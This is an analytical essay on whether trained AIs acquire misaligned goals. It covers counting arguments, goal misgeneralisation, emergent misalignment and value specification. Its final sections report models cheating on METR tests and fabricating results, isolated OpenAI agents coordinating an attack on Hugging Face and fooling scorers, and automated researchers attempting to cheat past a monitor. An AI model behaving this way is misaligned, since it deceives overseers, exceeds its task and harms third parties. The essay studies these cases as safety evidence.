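In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about neural networks. A network overfits when it gives the right answers to its training examples but poor answers to new ones. A network that generalises has to compute something fairly specific, while an overfitted network can give almost any answers to new examples, so there are far more ways to overfit than to generalise. By the strict argument, training should then nearly always produce overfitting.

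Their example is a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828

The network trained on 992 pairs. About 10^430,096,561 of the possible assignments get all of those right, but one of these picked at random would get only about one in 20,000 of the remaining sums right. Networks trained on this problem, however, learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

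Some networks fit their training data almost perfectly but do badly on new data. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained such networks, which scored below 53 per cent on new data, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary gradient descent produced a network that scored 98.5 per cent on the new data, even though many of the bad networks were close by in the space of possible settings. Larger networks can represent more functions that do badly on new data, yet they usually generalise better than smaller ones.

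Belrose and Pope say the counting argument goes wrong by relying on the principle of indifference, which treats every possibility as equally likely. The same principle leads to Bertrand's paradox about random chords. They say it works for dice only because people make dice to land evenly. They think the hazy version of the counting argument fails too, because many researchers once found it just as natural to argue that neural networks would overfit, and they were wrong. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

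Carlsmith replies that before anyone knew how networks generalise, it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously. Evidence since then shows that gradient descent favours networks with some property that overfitted ones lack. To extend this to schemers, someone has to identify that property and show that schemers also lack it. Similarly, if Bob went golfing in a town with a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, we have learned something about his hobbies, but not much about where he eats.

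The property might be a tendency to behave the same way on new examples as in training. A schemer could have that tendency, since it pursues the same goal throughout. The property might instead be simplicity, which might even favour schemers, because they can have very simple goals.

### Counting networks instead of behaviours

Steven Byrnes, commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, argues that counting and simplicity are two sides of the same coin. Suppose the settings of a network take up N bits, and k of those bits have to take particular values for the network to compute a certain function. The other N − k bits can be anything, so the number of networks that compute the function is

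2^(N − k)

A function that needs 1,000 fewer bits therefore has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many networks that compute it. An arbitrary table of answers to all 100 million addition problems takes up about 1.4 billion bits, while a short program that adds might need a few thousand. Among networks of a fixed size large enough to hold either, vastly more add than store any particular table, so counting networks needn't predict overfitting.

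Byrnes thinks the counting argument about goals still holds after this correction, because being helpful is one of very many possible goals and "pursue whatever goal happens to be in memory" is a shorter specification than "be helpful". But another commenter asks what the counting adds once goals are weighted by simplicity. By analogy, someone who sees 600 heads in 1,000 tosses of a coin can be confident that its chance of heads is between about 57 and 63 per cent, even though almost every possible guess about the coin's bias is wrong.

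The advantage of a simple goal may also be tiny. Carlsmith considers a model with a trillion adjustable numbers and at least 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty. If these concepts take up no more than 1 per cent of the model's capacity, honesty takes up about a millionth. A schemer would also need the concept of honesty to understand what its developers want, so an honest AI would need only one extra thing, a way to make honesty its goal. If the model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit label would be enough to pick out any one of them. At one number per bit, the label would take up one part in 20 billion of the model's capacity. A difference this small would matter only if little else separated schemers from honest AIs.

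Belrose and Pope's objection is decisive against an argument that gives every possible behaviour equal weight. But it doesn't justify their figure of 0.1 per cent, which would take positive evidence that training avoids schemers. They offer some, such as the tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. This counts against schemers because a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. But useful AIs also have to react strongly to small differences, such as the word "not" in an instruction, so this tendency can't be much of an obstacle to scheming.

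A reader of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* suggests starting with the count and revising it with evidence. In the reader's example, the odds that a random superintelligent network would be friendly are astronomically small. They rise to perhaps 20 per cent if the network first learned from a huge body of human writing, and to perhaps 50 per cent after further training. The reader made up these numbers to illustrate the reasoning, and nearly all of the final figure comes from the effects of training.

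Belrose and Pope also object that an AI may not have a goal separate from its behaviour. They discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. In a pond where the dots are mostly flies, natural selection doesn't separate the two. They answer that it doesn't need to, because a frog that behaves correctly in every situation it is likely to meet is aimed at the right thing in every way that matters. This answer works as long as the frog stays in its pond. If someone moved it to a place where most black dots were pellets, whether it ate would depend on whether it was aiming at flies or at dots.

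### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested AIs in conditions that differed from their training. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour.

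When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills but used them for the wrong goal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the altered levels. An agent that just kept moving right and jumping at random got it in 55.5 per cent, so most of the trained agent's successes were probably accidental.

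Langosco and colleagues found similar results in other games:

- In one maze, the agent trained on levels with a piece of cheese in the top right corner. When the cheese moved, the agent went to the corner anyway.
- In another, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. Offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape.
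- In a third game, the agent earned a reward for opening chests with keys, and keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although half of them were useless.

The keys example is closest to the worry about powerful AIs, because the agent came to pursue something that had only been a means to its reward.

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere.

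These results weigh against the strict counting argument. An enormous number of strange rules would also fit the mixed levels, such as going for the coin in those particular levels and running right in all others, but the agents mostly learned the rule their trainers wanted. Sometimes this takes more variation, though. In the maze with the cheese, the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

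*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains how a wrong goal can survive training when levels that expose it are rare. Suppose a mouse is trained to reach cheese, with scores from 0 to 1, and training stops once its average score is within 0.01 of the best possible. If the cheese is away from the corner in at most 1 per cent of levels, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop with that mouse. It will usually fail if the cheese is away from the corner in 90 per cent of later levels. The paper's theorem shows only that training could stop with such a mouse, not how likely that is.

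Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the mouse against an opponent that picks the levels where the mouse's score falls furthest below the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the opponent keeps picking levels where the cheese is away from the corner. They prove that a mouse within 0.01 of the best result by this standard will also be within 0.01 of the best possible average on any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more reliable than ordinary training but still sometimes failed.

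The proof assumes that developers can create the revealing levels and score them correctly. Both are easy when the goal is to find cheese. For a superintelligence, a revealing level might be one in which it could really take over the world, and nobody could safely include that in training. Developers could fake such a level, but a capable schemer might recognise the fake. The CoinRun agents couldn't reason about their training at all, so the fact that training quickly corrected them is better evidence about accidental wrong goals than about scheming.

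### Is evolution a good comparison?

Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet people mostly care about things like food and love. Langosco and colleagues give this as an example of a process that selects for one goal and produces creatures with others. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the comparison more heavily. They say that predicting a mature AI's preferences from its training will be as hard as it would have been to predict from evolution that people would like ice cream, and that those preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours.

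Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that evolution had much less control over people than developers have over an AI. Evolution could select only genes, which don't contain what a person learns during life, while gradient descent directly adjusts every number in the network. They think human learning is a better comparison. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. The three run an AI company, Mechanize, and say that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world.

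They are right that evolution had much cruder control over human brains than gradient descent has over a network, which is a good reason not to expect an AI's goals to be as far from its training as ours are from leaving descendants. But gradient descent also adjusted every number in the CoinRun agent, and the agent still learned to run to the right. Precise control over a network doesn't help if the training examples fail to distinguish the intended goal from another one. The comparison with children is also incomplete, because a child who learns a moral rule already has a human brain, with whatever dispositions make such rules easy to absorb, while an AI has to get any equivalent from its training.

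Their second complaint is that the theory of alien goals makes no testable predictions about present systems. Yudkowsky and Soares say friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers trained the AI to seem friendly and many different goals could produce that behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be poisoned, but they argue that nobody should think so without specific evidence.

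The cookie example is less comforting than it is meant to be. We trust our colleagues because, in our long experience, hardly anyone who shares food turns out to be a poisoner. We have no comparable record of AIs that could have taken over the world and chose not to. Still, a theory that fits both friendly and hostile behaviour gets little support from either, and Yudkowsky and Soares do cite hostile behaviour as support. Their list of alien behaviour includes AIs that blackmailed people, cheated at coding tasks, flattered users and praised Hitler.

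Barnett and colleagues point out that people do all of these things, so a theory of human drives explains them at least as well. They add that such behaviour is rare and that AIs rarely if ever seem to be plotting to kill everyone. That claim dates from November 2025 and needs checking against later incidents. A commenter on their essay replied that an AI could be dangerous without alien preferences, since a superintelligent person with selfish preferences might be disastrous too.

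### Insecure code and hostile answers

An experiment that Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025 gives better evidence about how goals change in training. They fine-tuned several large language models, which means they trained existing models further, on a narrow set of answers containing computer code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

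According to Nature Asia's press summary in Japanese (2026), the fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice on other subjects.

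Betley and colleagues' comparisons are as informative as their main result. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up, reports that the broad change didn't appear when the training examples contained either secure code or insecure code that was framed as educational. So flawed code wasn't enough by itself to make the models hostile. The natural explanation is that they picked up on what the examples implied about the assistant, which was helping a student in one case and quietly leaving users exposed in the other.

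Researchers later investigated why the change was so broad. A model could have scored well in training by becoming careless or malicious only about code. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post about one follow-up, says that different training runs converged on the same internal representation of general misalignment. It also says that the general change fitted the training examples better than the narrow one and held up better when the researchers disturbed the model. This account is second-hand, but if it is accurate, the models became broadly hostile because that was easier to learn, not because of the number of possible goals.

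These experiments may show that an AI's goals can shift in ways its developers don't foresee. Pablo Haya Coll, a researcher in computer linguistics at the Autonomous University of Madrid, says that training that seems narrow can cause wider problems unrelated to the original task. According to Intelligibberish, AI safety experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the result. It is still unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another, according to Nature Asia. If developers can't predict the effect of a few flawed programs, they have little reason to be confident about the effect of training a superintelligence.

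The other reading is that the models shifted in a way people can easily recognise. They started to talk like villains, a role that human writing describes in great detail, rather than developing a fixation on paperclips or on some pattern that has no name. This fits the theory of human drives better than the theory of alien ones, and suggests that the goals a language model can easily acquire are a small and unusual sample of all possible goals.

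The two readings are compatible, because a change can be easy to recognise afterwards but hard to predict. The second reading makes it more likely that an AI would care about people in some way, but that could include wanting to enslave them. The experiments also measured what the models said, and a model that sometimes recommends enslaving humanity may be playing a role without having a lasting goal that it would plan to achieve.

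If a bad habit can spread so widely from narrow examples, perhaps a good one can too, and a little training in honesty or kindness would affect everything an AI did. We can't tell from the models trained on secure code, because the original GPT-4o already gave no misaligned answers to the test questions, which left no room for improvement.

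## Can people make a future with humans the goal?

Developers who could reliably give an AI any goal they liked would still have to describe a good one. Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which uses a time machine to keep resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. The user gets the outcome they specify, but it can come about in any way the laws of physics allow.

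In Yudkowsky's story, the user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, can't go in after her. The pump doesn't understand English, so the user scans a photograph of her and sets the pump to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump also has a button for users who regret a wish, and it makes it extremely unlikely that anyone will press that button. A burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button.

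If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each new rule records one more of the user's judgements, but there are far too many possible ways to get her out to judge in advance. The user wanted her alive, healthy, not traumatised and still in touch with her friends, and would rather the family dog survived too. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

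How badly the wish goes depends on how strongly the pump favours distance. The pump multiplies the ordinary probability of each outcome by the chance that the outcome escapes a reset, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that without the pump the mother has a 10 per cent chance of being rescued and a one-in-a-million chance of being thrown clear by an explosion. If the pump resets time only when she is still inside, a rescue remains 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. But if each extra ten metres makes an outcome ten times as likely to escape a reset, and the explosion throws her 100 metres further than a firefighter would carry her, the explosion is 10¹⁰ times as likely as a rescue to escape a reset. It therefore becomes 100,000 times as likely as a rescue overall.

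A reader of the story objected that a modest wish would probably bring a rescuer, because rescues are much more common than explosions that throw people clear. That is true of burning buildings, but it helps less with a goal that ordinary events almost never achieve, such as curing every disease within a year. Every route to that goal is unusual, so the user can't rely on the most common one being safe.

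Developers face a similar problem when they choose how to score an AI in training. Reward misspecification means training an AI on a measure of success that differs from what its makers want. The website that rewarded its recommendation system for revenue and engagement, but not for its users' wellbeing, made this mistake. The designers of CoinRun avoided it by rewarding exactly what they wanted, but the agent still learned to run to the right.

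### When a goal turns out to mean nothing

Tegmark suggests that a goal might make sense to the people who choose it but not to an AI that understands the world better. In his example, developers tell an AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. The AI starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human consciousness and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark thinks the same could happen to a goal like making human life as meaningful as possible.

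He argues that words such as "good", "happy" and "meaningful" come from creatures whose preferences evolved, so a superintelligence might not be able to define them rigorously. A completely well-defined goal would specify how every particle should be arranged at the end of time, but there may be no end of time, and an arrangement reached earlier wouldn't usually last.

Tegmark lists some quantities that look definable, such as the computing capacity of the universe, the amount of consciousness in it, and the fraction of its matter in the form of some organism, such as humans or *E. coli*. None of these is a good goal. Maximising consciousness would favour ten billion people in unbearable pain over nine billion happy ones. Maximising the share of matter in human bodies would produce an enormous number of humans, probably in conditions nobody would choose.

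But an undefined goal isn't necessarily dangerous. If an AI's only goal were to send souls to heaven and it learned that souls don't exist, every future would be equally good by its standards, and it would have no reason to prefer one without people. The danger would come from whatever goal replaced the old one.

Tegmark also sets a very high standard for what counts as a well-defined goal. Nearly all of the eight billion people alive today are clearly living people, though there may be no precise answer for a frozen head or an uploaded mind. A goal can be vague in unusual cases and still rule out killing everyone. His argument is more worrying for someone who wants a near-best future, because most of that future's value could depend on difficult questions, such as which digital minds count and what makes their lives go well.

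Tegmark also worries that an AI might understand its goal perfectly but stop caring about it. People know that natural selection favoured ancestors who reproduced, but they use contraception anyway. He suggests that an AI might likewise find its makers' goal banal. This conflicts with Bostrom's argument that agents have reason to keep their goals. Tegmark points out that people often change their goals as they grow wiser, and that there is no evidence that this stops above some level of intelligence.

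### Goals that an AI has to learn

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen thinks that this kind of change might make a superintelligence safer. He starts by noting that even the goal "maximise paperclips" leaves a lot unspecified. An AI with this goal would need to know whether staples count, and whether a 20-nanometre paperclip counts if it could never hold paper. If a paperclip counts only when somebody might use it, the AI has to leave some people and paper in the world. Petersen and Bostrom agree that an AI would have to learn any complicated goal, because nobody could settle every such question in advance.

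It isn't obvious that an AI can learn a final goal. If it corrects the goal by some standard, that standard looks like its real final goal, and without a standard the change is arbitrary and the AI hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that the standard could be coherence, making beliefs and goals fit together without treating any of them as beyond question. An AI that learned there were no souls would then have to revise a goal that mentioned them. Petersen compares this to Ebenezer Scrooge, who seems to learn something when he changes what he values.

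Petersen then moves from coherence to ethics, returning to Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines a woman like him who books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. When Tuesday comes she will care about the pain and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the appointment. Petersen says she is at war with herself and fails to keep her goals stable. Bostrom thinks an intelligent agent would try to keep its goals stable.

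Software can copy, merge and rewrite itself, so a superintelligence would see no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that continued its projects. It would also see itself as continuing the projects of the people who made it, and those people as continuing the projects of others. Fitting its goals together with everyone else's would then be very close to ethical reasoning.

Petersen gives only about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He summarises his argument in six steps, five that he attributes to Bostrom and one of his own. If the steps were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 82 per cent to give a combined chance of 30 per cent. He accepts that the argument doesn't cover an AI with a simple goal that it doesn't need to learn, such as making as many copies as possible of one exactly specified piece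 of metal.

Petersen's own step, from the AI's future back to its makers' intentions, looks much less than 82 per cent likely to hold. An AI could know exactly why people had wanted paperclips, not care about those reasons, and still be coherent. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a perfectly consistent Caligula could want as much suffering as possible, and it isn't clear that adding beliefs about personal identity would change what this Caligula wants.

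A more practical proposal is to build an AI that is uncertain about what people want and treats their reactions as evidence. Suppose it gives a plan a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 2. If it asks first and people veto the plan if it is bad, the expected value is 6, so it has a reason to ask. But once it gives the plan a 99 per cent chance of being good, the expected values are 9.8 for going ahead and 9.9 for asking. If asking uses time or resources worth 0.5, it will go ahead without asking.

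That is fine if the AI has learned the right thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses the case where it hasn't, as part of a dispute between Yudkowsky's research institute and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The article's example is an AI that is supposed to serve human preferences but plans to fill the universe with paperclips in its best guess at humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about the colour, so asking people questions won't correct the rest of its goal.

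### Could an AI learn values as well as it learns faces?

Grace argues that much of the worry about incomplete goals dates from when people expected to write down an AI's values. A child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose, and someone who lists human values from memory may forget boredom, as in Yudkowsky's example. But image models that learn from photographs don't leave out noses. Grace shows eight computer-generated faces, which she didn't select, and all look normal.

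Some arithmetic shows how small a target those models hit. A colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels has three colour values per pixel and eight bits per value:

1,024 × 1,024 × 3 × 8 = 25,165,824 bits

There are therefore about 2^25,000,000 possible images. The main input of StyleGAN, a face generator, is a list of 512 numbers. At 16 bits each, these come to 8,192 bits, so they can select at most 2^8,192 different faces. Many other images would also pass for faces, because nobody would notice a change to the last bit of each colour value. If each generated face has 2^3,145,728 versions that look the same, all these versions together still make up only about one in 2^22,000,000 of all images.

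Choosing pixels at random would never produce a face, but a neural network trained on tens of thousands of photographs of faces produces one almost every time. The network learned what a face is from the photographs, without anyone having to write it down, and stored it in its adjustable numbers, so each new face needs only a short input. We can therefore infer little from a target's rarity about how hard it is to learn from examples.

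Grace also concludes that an AI's values would not have to match any one person's exactly. Different people have somewhat different values, and the same person might reach different values after two different periods of reflection. An AI whose values fell within this range would be no worse for someone than having other people in charge. Training would therefore have to get an AI's values close enough, but nobody knows how close that is. Grace adds that she can't think of a slight error in an AI's values that would be disastrous. One reader suggested that an AI's trainers might care only about reducing suffering, in which case a powerful AI could end all suffering by ending all life. Anyone else would consider that a large error, but the example shows that how close an AI is to human values depends on whose values are used for comparison.

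Soares replied that he would be impressed when the image a model scores as most face-like looks human. A network that recognises faces gives each image a score, and adjusting the pixels to maximise that score often produces a strange pattern that doesn't look like a person. Grace's defenders answered that face generators produce typical examples rather than searching for the highest score. When the main input is set to its most typical value, a generator produces an ordinary face.

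Both sides are right about the models they describe, but they disagree about which kind resembles an AI that plans. The same scoring errors can become more dangerous as an AI compares more plans. Suppose an AI scores plans by how good they are for people. It scores almost all of them correctly, but one plan in a million is terrible and mistakenly gets the highest score. If the AI picks a plan at random, the chance of a terrible one is one in a million. If it picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans, the chance is about 0.1 per cent. With a million plans it is 63 per cent, and with ten million it is more than 99.99 per cent.

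An AI could limit the damage by choosing at random from the best 1 per cent of ordinary plans instead of always taking the top one. In this example, the chance of a terrible plan would be one in 10,000, however many plans the AI considered. But the AI would give up whatever the very best plans could achieve, and a developer with competitors might not accept that.

Another weakness of the comparison is that people are extremely good at recognising faces but much worse at recognising plans with good long-term results. An AI trained on human judgements of plans would learn what looks good to people. So Grace's argument is more convincing for "don't kill everyone", which people can judge easily, than for a near-best future.

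### Knowing what people want

Large language models have made the debate less hypothetical, because people can now ask them about values directly. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that Yudkowsky and his colleagues should have become more optimistic when GPT-4 appeared. A model that understands human values might still lie about them or stay silent, but Barnett claims that GPT-4 could tell people whether outcomes were good or bad nearly as reliably as an average person. He also claims that it generally did what people meant rather than exactly what they said.

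Barnett claims that Yudkowsky and Soares had expected this to be hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene quite realistic for a fictional portrayal of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future AIs to fail so badly at such a task. He concludes that the complexity of human values is a reason to let an AI learn them, but is little evidence of how hard the rest of the problem is.

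Yudkowsky rejects the inference. In a preface he added to the Outcome Pump story in May 2024, he says that the complexity of human values matters for what an AI has to want, and that he never thought a superintelligence would find those values hard to predict. Elsewhere he compares progress in understanding values to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be a real part of the machine but were never the main difficulty.

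Barnett had already granted most of this. He claims only that GPT-4 can supply a usable description of human values, and he says explicitly that he isn't claiming it cares about them. If it can describe them, a developer might not need to put a whole morality into an AI's goal. The goal could be a short instruction to ask the language model what is good and do that.

One critic answered that "dial a random number and ask whoever picks up" is a short instruction too. A reader replied that a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model built into the AI could follow the AI's reasoning at every step. That is a real advantage, but a planner that searched for whatever the language model rated most highly would in effect be searching for plans the model had overrated, as in the example of the ten million plans. It might also find a way to tamper with the ratings.

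Another reply is that better models do make human values easier to point to, but they do the same for every other goal. In Carlsmith's example, a 50-bit label could pick out honesty among a model's concepts. A label of the same length could pick out anything else the model understood, so training won't necessarily select honesty just because its label is short.

Barnett seems to have the stronger argument about whether people can describe a goal to an AI, at least a coarse one. A present-day language model knows, without anyone having to write a rule, that using explosives to throw someone's mother out of a burning building isn't a rescue. But the case for danger never depended only on describing the goal. Barnett's critics also need evidence for their claim that language models merely predict what people want. One reader asked how anyone could know this, since training changes a model's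 behaviour, which is some evidence that it changes the model's motives. The natural place to look for an answer is what models do when they understand an instruction and have a reason to ignore it.

### What capable models did in 2026

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and reported the results in June. It defines cheating as trying to score better by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges in its documentation that the model sometimes cheated and made up research results.

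The model cheated so much that METR couldn't measure its ability properly. METR tries to find the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Its estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

One would expect this from a model that has learned to pass tests rather than do what the tests are for. It doesn't prove that the model has a lasting goal, or even that it always knew it was breaking a rule. METR was mainly testing capabilities, not motives, and it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

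METR also found the openness of the misbehaviour partly reassuring. If OpenAI's monitoring could catch cheating and attempts to hide it, it would probably catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR would be more worried if the next models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says that it didn't change its conclusions as a result.)

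An incident in July gives clearer evidence about motives. During an OpenAI evaluation of cybersecurity skills, AI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another began to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers read more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, and that they joined in mainly because they wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored and tended to help other agents.

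Many of these agents had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, so they could not pass honestly. A person in that position could have reported the problem and stopped, but the agents looked for ways to fool the scoring system. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

This is a serious problem for the hope that moral understanding will be enough. The agents could recognise the attack as wrong, the ability Barnett credits to language models, but this didn't stop them. The incident also fits Bostrom's account of instrumental convergence, since a goal as narrow as passing a test led the agents to seek access to another company's computers.

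The incident is much weaker evidence that AIs have alien or murderous goals. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents' goals were about the evaluation. When agents reasoned about altering their records, they wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Their willingness to help one another suggests that training can produce concern for others without anyone planning it, though here the others were AIs, and the people at Hugging Face got no benefit.

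The investigation doesn't explain where these tendencies came from. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and their remit didn't cover earlier incidents during training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If the agents learned that any passing score was worth having, the cause would be reward misspecification, and better scoring might fix much of the problem. If they received accurate rewards and still learned the wrong goal, developers would need different training examples. Working in a group may also have made the misbehaviour worse. In separate research, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

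### Can AIs help to correct AIs?

The most encouraging result of the summer came in August, when Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude tried to fix ten kinds of alignment failure in other AIs, including deception, flattery and violations of privacy. Taking one failure at a time, Claude read the research literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a model and used the results to improve them. For each failure, it found a fix that helped without reducing the general abilities that Anthropic measured.

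Anthropic judged each method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. Raising a model's score from 60 to 94 out of 100, for example, would close 34 of the 40 missing points, or 85 per cent. Across the ten failures, Claude's methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. For deception in one small model, they closed 85 per cent on average, while proposals from six experienced human researchers closed 20 per cent. Claude had an advantage in this comparison, because it could test and revise its ideas more than 150 times, while the human researchers couldn't revise theirs at all.

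Trying so many methods and keeping the best one creates the same risk as choosing the highest-scoring plan, since the method may score well only because of a weakness in the test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner checked for this with tests that Claude hadn't seen, and they say in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that the best methods worked on those tests too. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude had used to develop them.

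In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that hadn't yet had most of its usual alignment training. Within 60 hours it found a method that closed 65 per cent of the gap using only about 2,000 training examples. The version Anthropic released closed 72 per cent. This matters for superintelligence because people may eventually have to rely on weaker AIs to train stronger ones.

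These results are evidence that developers can push a model's behaviour in a chosen direction. They also suggest that some good habits spread beyond the examples used to teach them, as the bad habits did in the experiments with insecure code. But Claude could work only on failures that people already knew how to measure. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a test, and that it didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

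The automated researchers also occasionally tried to cheat. A monitoring model found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4 per cent. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, because the automated researchers' attempts to misbehave still tend to appear in their written reasoning. It warns that this might not be true of future models. If a later model stopped revealing such plans, a drop in detected attempts could mean that it was cheating less or hiding it better.
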